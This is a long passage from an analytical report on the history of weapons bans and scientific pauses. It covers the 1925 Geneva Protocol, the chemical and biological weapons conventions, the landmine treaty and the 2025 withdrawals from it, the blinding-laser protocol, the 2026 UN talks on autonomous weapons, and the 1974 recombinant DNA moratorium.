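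### The Geneva Protocol of 1925

After the war, supporters of gas exaggerated what it would do in the next one, and the alarm they caused helped lead to new efforts to ban it. Price and Tannenwald describe how chemical companies in the United States and Britain made these claims because they wanted tariffs, while the armies' gas departments made them to avoid being shut down.

At a naval conference in Washington in 1921–22, a subcommittee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon and forbidding only its use against civilians. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, still pushed through a complete ban on using gas in war. The other delegates agreed because the ban seemed only to repeat earlier rules and would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The treaty never took effect, but diplomats in Geneva borrowed its wording in 1925.

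The negotiators of the Geneva Protocol had met to regulate the arms trade. Countries without a chemical industry objected to an American proposal to ban exports of poison gas, because it would have left them without gas while their stronger neighbours kept theirs. Controlling production looked no easier, since the same factories could make dyes and medicines. The negotiators came to see that they needed a worldwide ban on using these weapons before they could control anything else about them, according to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015).

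The Geneva Protocol, signed on 17 June 1925, prohibits the use of gas and bacteriological weapons in war. It does not ban developing, making or stockpiling them, and it has no means of verification. NTI's *Geneva Protocol* points out that many members reserved the right to retaliate in kind, which made the protocol in effect a promise not to use gas first. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all reserved this right, according to FAS's *Geneva Protocol*.

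The United States signed the protocol but did not ratify it until 1975. At Senate hearings in the 1920s, David Reed complained that the protocol would force American soldiers to blow up or bayonet enemies whom they could have blinded with gas "for an hour or so" and disarmed.

### Why the great powers held back in 1939–1945

Italy and Japan both used poison gas against countries that could not retaliate in kind. Italy had ratified the protocol, but it used mustard gas against Ethiopia, another member, in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed the protocol but not ratified it, used gas against Chinese troops many hundreds of times between 1937 and 1945, and also spread plague and other diseases in China.

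Many Europeans expected the same in the next war, and by September 1939 the British government had handed out about 38 million gas masks. Germany, Britain and the United States all built up large stocks. Yet they hardly used gas against one another's armies or cities, even as their bombers burned whole towns. (This restraint did not extend to the Holocaust, in which Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers.)

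Fear of retaliation is the most familiar explanation. Both sides threatened to reply in kind, and the threats were credible because the protocol had let them keep their weapons. In December 1943 German bombers sank an American ship in the Italian port of Bari, and mustard gas leaked from bombs it was carrying in case Germany used gas first. Germany had deadlier nerve agents that the Allies lacked, but the chemist Otto Ambros had told Hitler in 1943 that the Allies probably had them too.

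Price and Tannenwald do not think fear of retaliation is enough to explain why gas was not used. The United States did not use it against Japanese troops dug into caves on Pacific islands, even though it would have been very effective there and, in their view, there was no threat of retaliation. They also ask why leaders who accepted firebombing and submarine attacks on civilian ships would have particularly feared gas.

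Gas may have had little military value. Soldiers with masks and training could survive it, and an army that used it had to advance through its own contamination. But this argument is weaker when the enemy is unprotected, and Price and Tannenwald note that military staffs often judged gas useful. The armies of 1939 were also poorly prepared to fight with gas, but that lack of preparation itself needs explaining. Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral objections had kept gas from becoming a standard weapon.

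The political scientist Richard Price later wrote a book on this taboo. He argues that each decade without gas made people more certain that nobody should use it. BackStory's *Rules of Engagement* summarises his view by comparing the taboo to a dotted line that had become "a solid red line" by the end of the century.

Jeffrey Legro, another political scientist, offered a rival explanation in the 1990s. States had also agreed on quite precise rules against submarines sinking merchant ships without warning, but they soon broke them. Legro attributed the difference to the cultures of armed forces, because some navies wanted to use submarines this way, while few army officers were enthusiastic about gas.

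British decisions during the war suggest that the taboo did little to restrain leaders in an emergency. In 1940 Britain planned to spray gas on the beaches if German troops landed. In July 1944, while flying bombs were falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs for a "cold-blooded calculation" of whether using gas would benefit Britain, and dismissed the moral objection as a matter of fashion. They advised that gas would not be decisive and that Germany would retaliate. He gave way, complaining that he could not take on "the parsons and the warriors at the same time".

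The taboo probably mattered most before the war, when it discouraged armies from making gas part of their normal plans. A leader who wanted to use gas then had to make a special decision, and his advisers could cite retaliation and poor results as reasons not to. Neither the taboo nor the threat of retaliation protected Ethiopia or China. Price and Tannenwald add that European powers thought different rules applied to colonial wars, and Italy claimed that Ethiopia was "not worthy of the rank of a civilized nation". Ethiopia was also unable to retaliate, so its case cannot show whether that attitude or the lack of a deterrent mattered more.

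A better test is later wars in which the side with gas did not have to fear a gas attack in return. Price and Tannenwald list Korea, Vietnam and the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, among others, as cases of restraint. Some of these cases now look weaker. French archives and veterans' testimony have shown that French troops in Algeria used gas against fighters in caves. The United States used tear gas on a large scale in Vietnam and said the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. Egypt used lethal gas in Yemen in the 1960s.

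Iraq used gas against Iranian troops in the 1980s and against its own Kurdish citizens. It did not admit this until the last year of the war, and even then it claimed to support the general rule against chemical weapons. Price and Tannenwald take this as a sign of how strong the taboo had become, since Germany had openly defended gas as humane in 1915. The taboo did not help the victims, and the Geneva Protocol did not require other states to act.

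### Nixon's renunciation and the 1972 convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit itself to defensive research. He kept the chemical arsenal, promising only that the United States would not use lethal gas first.

Nixon's government had just completed a review of chemical and biological weapons. Advisers, including outside scientists, argued that a nuclear power did not need biological weapons to deter anyone. Nixon put this more crudely to his speechwriter William Safire: "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Biological weapons also act slowly and depend on the weather, so a commander could not count on them in battle. An American programme might also show poorer countries how to build a weapon of mass destruction far more cheaply than a nuclear bomb.

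The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep biological weapons as an option, and trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that they could work across large areas. But the United States did not need them and had good reason to keep others from getting them, so it gave them up. This still counts as a halt, because the country had a working arsenal and no agreement required it to stop.

Britain proposed in 1968 negotiating on biological weapons separately from gas, and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans developing, making or keeping biological agents except in types and quantities that peaceful or protective work can justify. As with uranium enrichment, whether the work is allowed depends largely on its purpose, because even defensive research can require samples of the agent that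 causes a disease.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Western governments accepted this partly because they doubted inspections could work and partly because they did not think a country would gain much by cheating.

### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

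The Soviet government saw more value in these weapons. It was one of the convention's three official sponsors, yet it enlarged its secret programme soon after signing. In the early 1970s the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov and others persuaded Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, that the country had to catch up in genetics and could apply it to weapons. The government set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that made some medicines and vaccines as cover for its weapons work. At its height in the 1980s the whole programme, including military laboratories, employed tens of thousands of people.

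Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, emigrated to the United States in 1992 and later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and had assumed the Americans had only hidden their programme better. The Soviet Union might well have cheated even if it had trusted the United States, but the treaty gave neither side any way to show that it had ended its programme.

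An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American intelligence suspected an accident at a military laboratory in the city. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had lobbied for Nixon's decision, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible.

Meselson could not take a team to Sverdlovsk until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The KGB had confiscated hospital records, but local pathologists had hidden tissue samples and notes. The team interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been during the day. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and animals had died in villages farther along the same line. The findings, published in 1994, left little doubt that anthrax had escaped into the air from the laboratory.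 President Boris Yeltsin had already admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible.

After the outbreak, the United States had strong reason to suspect a violation but could not prove one without access to the site. Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director, gave the first detailed account of Biopreparat when he defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect. Under a 1992 agreement, American and British experts visited some of the civilian sites, but Russia never opened its main military laboratories to them.

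The convention may still have discouraged other countries. Richard Guthrie, who has followed the talks for years, writes in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that biological weapons spread less widely than many people had feared, and he gives the treaty much of the credit. But it is hard to know how many governments wanted these weapons before the ban. Most had no advanced programme to give up, and the government with the largest programme ignored the ban.

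### Declarations and supervised destruction

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 took the opposite approach to checking compliance. Each member declares its weapons and the factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague compare the declaration with what they find on site, secure the stocks and watch their destruction. Civilian companies also report on chemicals that could be used in weapons, and inspectors visit some of their plants. The American chemical industry helped design the system, partly to make sure it protected trade secrets.

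A member can also demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No government used this right in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the government that requested it.

On 7 July 2023 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) confirmed that the last declared stockpile had been destroyed. Inspectors had verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agent since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 (OPCW, 2023). Russia and the United States had declared most of it. Russia finished in 2017, and the United States in 2023, eleven years after its final deadline, largely because old munitions are difficult to destroy safely near towns. The convention achieved much more than the nuclear treaties have, since members with large arsenals gave up all the weapons they had declared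 and let outsiders watch.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, but Egypt and North Korea never joined and Israel has not ratified it. Price and Tannenwald describe how Arab governments objected to giving up chemical weapons while Israel kept an undeclared nuclear arsenal. These governments asked why the ban did not extend to nuclear weapons, but they did not defend the use of gas.

Chemical weapons inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, could account only for what a country had declared. In March 2018, less than six months after Russia said it had finished destroying its chemical weapons, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned a former Russian spy with a nerve agent that Soviet scientists had developed. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied involvement.

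### What inspectors missed in Syria

Syria shows the same weakness on a larger scale. It joined the convention in September 2013 under threat of American air strikes, weeks after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta had killed hundreds of people, and by some counts more than 1,400. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried them out of the country in 2014, during a civil war, and other member states destroyed them all.

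Price (2013), in *Taboo or Not Taboo*, thought the episode had strengthened the taboo, because the outcry was widespread and both sides in the war denied using gas. But the attacks continued after Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) describes the government's sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and the use of chlorine in Douma in 2018. The United States responded to both with air strikes. The OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021, but this made little difference to Bashar al-Assad's government.

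Treating gas as a special case is also open to a moral objection. Price (2013) observed in *The World's Red Line* that the Ghouta attack moved foreign governments to act when more than 100,000 earlier deaths had not. Michelle Bentley, a critic of the taboo, has argued that the focus on gas diverted attention from the far larger number of Syrians killed by bombs and bullets.

Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014 but could not search freely until rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several sites (Associated Press, 2026). In August they watched Syria's new government destroy 42 aerial bombs, the first verified destruction of chemical munitions there since 2014. Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that the bombs were empty and that 19 of the 26 questions about the original declaration remained open.

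In early November an OPCW team found more equipment that was probably used in Syria's old chemical weapons programme, according to an Arabic-language report by Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Syria told the OPCW's annual conference that month that it had handed over more than 100,000 pages of documents.

Inspections in Syria removed most of a large arsenal from a country at war, which a treaty like the BWC could not have done, and left a record of unanswered questions that later inspectors could use. But they did not stop a government that hid some of its weapons and was willing to accept the penalties.

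### How much the inspections explain

The contrast between the two treaties is strong evidence for inspections. The Soviet Union built a huge secret programme under the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, while Russia destroyed about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which required them. But the Cold War ended between the two treaties. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev accepted intrusive inspections, which Brezhnev would almost certainly have refused, and in 1990 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks. Better relations made inspections possible and also made both sides more willing to disarm.

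Chemical weapons had also lost much of their value to the great powers by then. Their troops had protective equipment, their other weapons were becoming more accurate, and they could threaten nuclear retaliation. Nixon's advisers had said much the same about biological weapons in 1969. The taboo may partly explain this low value, since an army that rarely trains with gas will not find it very useful. Even so, neither convention required the United States to give up a weapon it thought it needed.

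Governments disagree about a weapon's value. The Soviet Union thought biological weapons were worth an enormous effort when the United States did not, and Assad had more use for gas than any nuclear power did. Inspections matter most when a government still values the weapon, because one that sees no value in it has little reason to cheat. The chemical convention has worked well with states that were ready to disarm, but much less well with a state that was not. Its record provides little evidence about whether inspections could hold back a technology that all the leading powers still wanted.

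### Talks on verifying the biological convention

Since the 1990s diplomats have been trying to fill some of the gaps in the biological convention. They spent years negotiating a verification protocol, but the United States refused to support it in 2001. It argued that the proposed visits would not catch a determined cheat and could expose commercial secrets and work on defences against disease. Drug companies shared the concern about secrets. The Carnegie Endowment says the convention still works as "a gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings".

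In 2022 members of the Biological Weapons Convention put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group. President Trump surprised them in September 2025 by telling the UN that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel (2025), in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*, advised diplomats to use the political opening rather than pick apart the details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel indeed* was more sceptical and warned that other parts of the US government might not have endorsed the idea. Software could help sort trade records or scientific papers, but inspectors would still have to visit suspicious laboratories.

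The working group met in Geneva in August 2026. Its Brazilian chairman opened by citing recent reports of AI designing viruses that do not exist in nature. By the end of the week delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They settled almost all of the verification section, but it mainly sets out what later discussions might cover and would not provide for inspections.

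The group decides by consensus, so a single country can block the report. Iran and Russia had objected to parts of it at earlier sessions. In August the United States questioned wording about "legally-binding" verification, despite Trump's promise. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes another dispute, between countries that want easier access to biological materials and technology and countries that want to keep export controls.

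The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and a review conference follows in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, told delegates that he was optimistic but that the whole process could implode if they failed to agree. Some are asking privately whether to take the work elsewhere. Guthrie suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an obvious choice, because it bans the use of these weapons and investigating alleged attacks would fall within that ban.

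## Landmines, blinding lasers and autonomous weapons

Some diplomats now suggest moving the talks on biological weapons to another forum. In the 1990s, a group of governments secured a ban on anti-personnel landmines by moving those talks to a new forum. The original forum for the landmine talks banned blinding lasers in 1995 and has been discussing autonomous weapons since 2014.

### How the Ottawa Treaty left out the great powers

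An anti-personnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes close, and can do so decades after a war ends. In the early 1990s mines killed or maimed many thousands of people a year, most of them civilians, in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan.

Governments usually dealt with such weapons through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In May 1996 they tightened the rules on how armies could use mines but did not ban the weapons.

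That October the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting governments back before the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban. Governments had to accept that aim before joining the negotiations, and the rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, where mines help guard the border with the North, and for years to comply with the ban. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew from the talks. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

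The Ottawa Treaty took effect in March 1999. Members may not use, develop, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear their minefields, although many have needed extensions. The treaty does not cover anti-vehicle mines, and it has no permanent inspection body. Campaigners publish a yearly report, the *Landmine Monitor*, that names governments they suspect of breaking the rules. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined.

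### What the treaty changed

Members of the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. More than 50 countries once made them, and campaigners now list about a dozen as producers, not all of them active. Open trade between governments almost stopped. The treaty was not the only reason, since the United States had already halted its exports in 1992, but several other countries that stayed outside the treaty also stopped exporting. The United States has used almost no anti-personnel mines since the 1991 Gulf War.

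The *Landmine Monitor* recorded more than 9,000 deaths and injuries in 1999 and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. These figures include casualties from other explosives left behind by wars. They also miss many victims, especially in the early years, so the real fall was probably larger. Peace in Angola and Cambodia and money for clearance also helped. The count had risen to at least 6,279 by 2024. Myanmar, which never joined the Mine Ban Treaty and whose army still lays mines, had the most casualties. Rebel groups there and elsewhere make their own mines, and no treaty between governments binds them directly.

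The landmine ban reduced the production, trade and use of a weapon that armies had treated as ordinary for decades, even though the largest military powers did not join. But most of the governments that gave up mines did not expect to be invaded.

### The withdrawals of 2025

Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed that expectation along Russia's western border. Russian forces laid vast minefields, which did much to slow Ukraine's counter-offensive in 2023. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Ottawa Treaty, saying that the military threat to NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced on 1 April that it also intended to leave. It had joined only in 2012 and had then destroyed about a million mines.

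A withdrawal takes effect six months after a member notifies the UN. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have announced plans to make mines again. Norway, which also borders Russia, remains a member, as do about 160 other states.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the treaty, a country at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war is over. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025, but in July Ukraine told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. It argued that Russia, which is not a member, used mines without limit. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and several members objected. The United States had already begun sending Ukraine anti-personnel mines in late 2024.

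The five countries that left broke no rule, and all said they would still protect civilians under the laws of war. But they left when they thought they might need mines, which is when a ban is supposed to matter. Mines still let a small army slow a larger one, whereas poison gas had lost most of its military use by the 1990s. The ban lasted more than 25 years for these countries' neighbours, but much less for some of the countries with most to fear.

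### Why states agreed to ban blinding lasers

In October 1995, a few months before they failed to ban mines, the CCW's members adopted a protocol on blinding lasers. The United States, Russia and China later joined it. Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had brought together eye doctors, soldiers and lawyers to study it.

The ban came when armies were close to fielding blinding lasers but had not yet done so on any scale. The US Army was developing a rifle-mounted laser that could damage eyes, and a Chinese company was offering one for export in 1995. The Pentagon changed its policy in September and cancelled the Army's laser in October.

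The protocol prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, or transferring them to anyone. It does not forbid research or production. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and target an enemy's optical equipment, and the protocol does not apply if one of these lasers incidentally blinds a soldier. Lasers that dazzle people temporarily also remain legal.

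Because this definition was narrow, governments gave up very little. A blinding laser needs a clear line of sight, and armies had many other ways to put a soldier out of action. The injury was also easy to imagine and hard to justify, because doctors could do almost nothing for a burnt retina. Officers also had a selfish reason to agree, because a cheap, silent weapon that blinded people could spread to terrorists or be used against their own troops.

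### Whether the laser ban is a precedent

Campaigners against autonomous weapons often cite the laser protocol as proof that governments can ban a weapon in advance. The American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in 2015 that it is a poor precedent. Few armies wanted blinding lasers, and a short definition could separate them from the lasers armies did want. Autonomous weapons can react faster than a person, keep working when an enemy jams the radio link and put fewer soldiers at risk. Crootof also argued that some were already in service, so a ban would not be pre-emptive.

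Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the opposite case that year. They argued that governments had acted against blinding lasers out of moral revulsion and fear that the weapons would spread, and that people had the same concerns about machines that decide whom to kill. A ban could also leave related technology alone, as the protocol had left other lasers alone.

The campaigners have a good answer to the fear that a ban would hold back civilian robotics, but a weaker one to Crootof's point about usefulness. Revulsion was enough to make governments give up blinding lasers, which they hardly wanted. The landmine treaty did restrict a useful weapon, but it succeeded only by leaving out the governments that most wanted to keep landmines.

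### Twelve years of talks and four votes

The CCW's members held their first informal meeting on lethal autonomous weapons in May 2014, a year before the open letter from AI researchers. In December 2016 they set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 members gave the group until 2026 to develop the elements of a possible "instrument", a word that leaves open whether the result would be legally binding. By September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2025), a coalition of campaign groups.

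Supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto but resolutions are not binding. Its disarmament committee approved a resolution in November 2023, and Egypt's delegate then warned that an algorithm must not fully control decisions to kill, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The full Assembly later adopted the resolution with 152 votes in favour. A similar resolution received 166 votes a year later, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

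In October 2026, 163 states in the committee supported a call for negotiations. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea. Support has been large and almost flat since 2024, but the United States, one of the governments whose agreement matters most, has moved from voting for the 2023 resolution to opposing such resolutions.

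### The dispute over definition

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This covers some weapons that navies and armies have used for decades, such as ship-mounted guns that shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Few governments would give those up, so a ban using this definition would need exceptions.

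China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. A weapon would count as autonomous only if it was lethal, operated without any human involvement from start to finish, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately and learned in ways that went beyond human expectations. No sensible commander would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on using it without giving up anything it was likely to build.

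The ICRC tries to avoid the problem by dividing autonomous weapons by what they do. It wants to prohibit those that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A gun that fires only at missiles could remain legal. Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) reports that the ICRC's Cordula Droege does not want all autonomous weapons banned, but considers machines that target people a moral line nobody should cross. The ICRC's proposal is closer to the laser protocol than a general ban would be, although it still forbids something armies may want.

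In September 2026 the 128 CCW members agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). But the news agency RBC-Ukraine says American and Russian delegates spent about 15 hours amending the draft and removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

Even with an agreed definition, compliance would be hard to verify. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty distinguished two missiles that looked alike from outside by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. They point out that nobody has a comparable test for AI, because researchers still cannot reliably infer a model's behaviour from its internal workings. A drone that waits for an operator's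 approval may differ only in its software from one that does not, and its owner could change that software after the inspectors left.

### What the governments want

The United States largely prefers each state to control its own weapons under existing humanitarian law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. American policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which gives commanders more discretion than the "meaningful human control" that campaigners demand. Russia also says existing law is enough and has resisted any negotiations.

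China's position is more ambiguous. In November 2026, China, Iran, Ukraine and many European states were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, which also relies on the Guardian. If China still holds to its 2018 definition, supporting a protocol would require it to give up little.

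More than 100 states want new law. In October 2026 an Irish-led group of 50 proposed 25 days of negotiations during 2027, ending with a draft protocol. Bot Mutiny includes France and Germany in that group, but Antena 3 lists them among the countries that opposed a binding law, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Both may be partly right. Head Topics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was promoting a mixture of binding and voluntary rules, which reporters could describe as either support for a treaty or resistance to it.

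### What the war in Ukraine has done to the argument

The case for a ban in advance depended on the weapons not yet existing. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones with their pilots, so both have strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Qubit describes drones with a "last-mile" capability, meaning that AI takes control for the final approach. A person has usually picked the target by then, so many of these drones would fall outside a strict definition of an autonomous weapon. But software that can follow a chosen vehicle through smoke and jamming is a large part of what a drone would need to choose a target itself.

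Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of flying each one by hand, according to RBC-Ukraine. Manufacturers there still expect a person to decide whether to strike. Stop Killer Robots says that armies have already tested or deployed fully autonomous weapons, including in this war. But ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributes the claim to activists, who speak of a few instances, and says the weapons have not been widely used.

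Israel has used AI to compile lists of targets in Gaza. If an officer approves each strike, the system is not an autonomous weapon under most definitions, even if the officer has only seconds to review the target. A treaty that required only that a human order each strike might not restrict this practice.

The war in Ukraine has weakened the comparison with blinding lasers, because governments can now see what partial autonomy is worth in battle. States banned landmines after decades of use, so the war has not made a ban on autonomous weapons pointless. But campaigners have to persuade armies to give up something they have or are close to having, and the withdrawals from the Ottawa Treaty suggest that a threatened country may refuse. Ukraine, however, was open to a protocol on autonomous weapons even after it had suspended the landmine treaty.

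### The Geneva conference of November 2026

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026. The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide whether to start negotiating one. On the first day, Russia objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups, which forced the talks into an informal format. A clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year, while the United States proposed taking five years.

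Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the final night. On Friday afternoon delegates were discussing a "framework protocol". Supporters of a treaty then gave way step by step, and by about two in the morning the text proposed negotiating "an instrument" whose legal force would be decided later. Russia still objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

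The conference ended with that result early on Saturday 21 November. A group of experts has two years to draft an instrument by consensus and recommend whether it should be binding. Løvold, whose employer, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, blames the United States as well as Russia, but diplomats quoted by Antena 3 said the Americans had looked for a compromise while the Russians deliberately stalled.

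Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and its view seems better founded. The members already had a mandate to develop elements of an instrument, and Russia or the United States can block the next step just as easily in 2028.

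Løvold thinks states that want rules will have to make them elsewhere, as governments did with landmines and, in 2008, with cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. More than 100 states are in favour, so they could probably produce a treaty quickly, but it would probably start without the United States, Russia and Israel. Landmine production fell even though the great powers stayed out of the landmine treaty, partly because dozens of countries made mines and many of them joined. An autonomous weapons treaty could have a similar effect only if countries that are developing these weapons, such as Ukraine, Turkey and South Korea, also signed.

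## Pauses called by scientists: recombinant DNA, heritable gene editing and mirror life

Most of the weapons discussed so far already existed, or nearly did, when people tried to restrict them. Biologists have three times asked one another to hold back from a line of research before it had harmed anyone: recombinant DNA in 1974, editing the genes of future children in 2015, and building organisms from mirror-image molecules in 2024.

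### The letter of July 1974

Researchers make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. In the early 1970s they learned to splice a foreign gene into a bacterium, which copied the gene every time it divided. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to do this with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. He intended to use *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease. In 1971 the biologist Robert Pollack warned him that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes among people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

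By 1973 the technique was easy enough for many laboratories to use. Researchers at a conference that summer asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers, and Berg gathered a small committee. In a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974, the committee asked scientists throughout the world to postpone some experiments until somebody had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. According to Time's *Doomsday*, these were experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that could make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The committee advised caution about putting other animal genes into bacteria but did not ask anyone to stop.

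Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violations are known. The library calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time magazine saw the physicists' secrecy of 1939 as a forerunner, but Berg's committee asked biologists not to do the experiments, whereas Szilard had asked his colleagues to withhold their results.

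### How Asilomar ended the pause

In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what to do next. Some wanted to lift the pause at once. Lawyers warned them that researchers and universities could be liable if a laboratory worker fell ill, which seems to have made agreement easier.

They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed more of both, and a few, such as those with genes from the most dangerous microbes, were still off limits.

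The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these principles into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was not satisfied and held up the riskier work at Harvard and MIT for another half year.

Later evidence was reassuring. The laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the gut. In the late 1970s NIH scientists tested something close to Pollack's fear in a high-security laboratory, by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH relaxed its rules from 1979 and within a few years had exempted most experiments. The remaining guidelines are still in force, although NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing them with a policy that covers all biological hazards and reduces the administrative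 requirements for low-risk work.

The pause therefore lasted about seven months and then gave way to managed adaptation. Its organisers got the time they wanted to write safety rules. The pause did not stop the technology or limit its spread for long, but they had not intended it to.

James Watson, who had signed the letter, and some other biologists later said that the danger had been imaginary and the fuss a mistake. They were relying on experiments that nobody had done in 1974. The stronger complaint is that the strict rules outlasted the pause by several years and slowed useful work.

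### Why the scientists complied

In 1974 the field was small, and the researchers who could do the experiments mostly knew one another. Most depended on public grants, and a laboratory that broke the pause would have had trouble publishing its results. Researchers also knew that their rivals were waiting. The letter promised a conference within months, so nobody was being asked to give up a career.

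They also had little money at stake. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) says in its abstract that the techniques had no practical uses yet, though significant ones were expected. Commercial interest was only beginning. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, and Genentech, the first big biotechnology company, opened in 1976.

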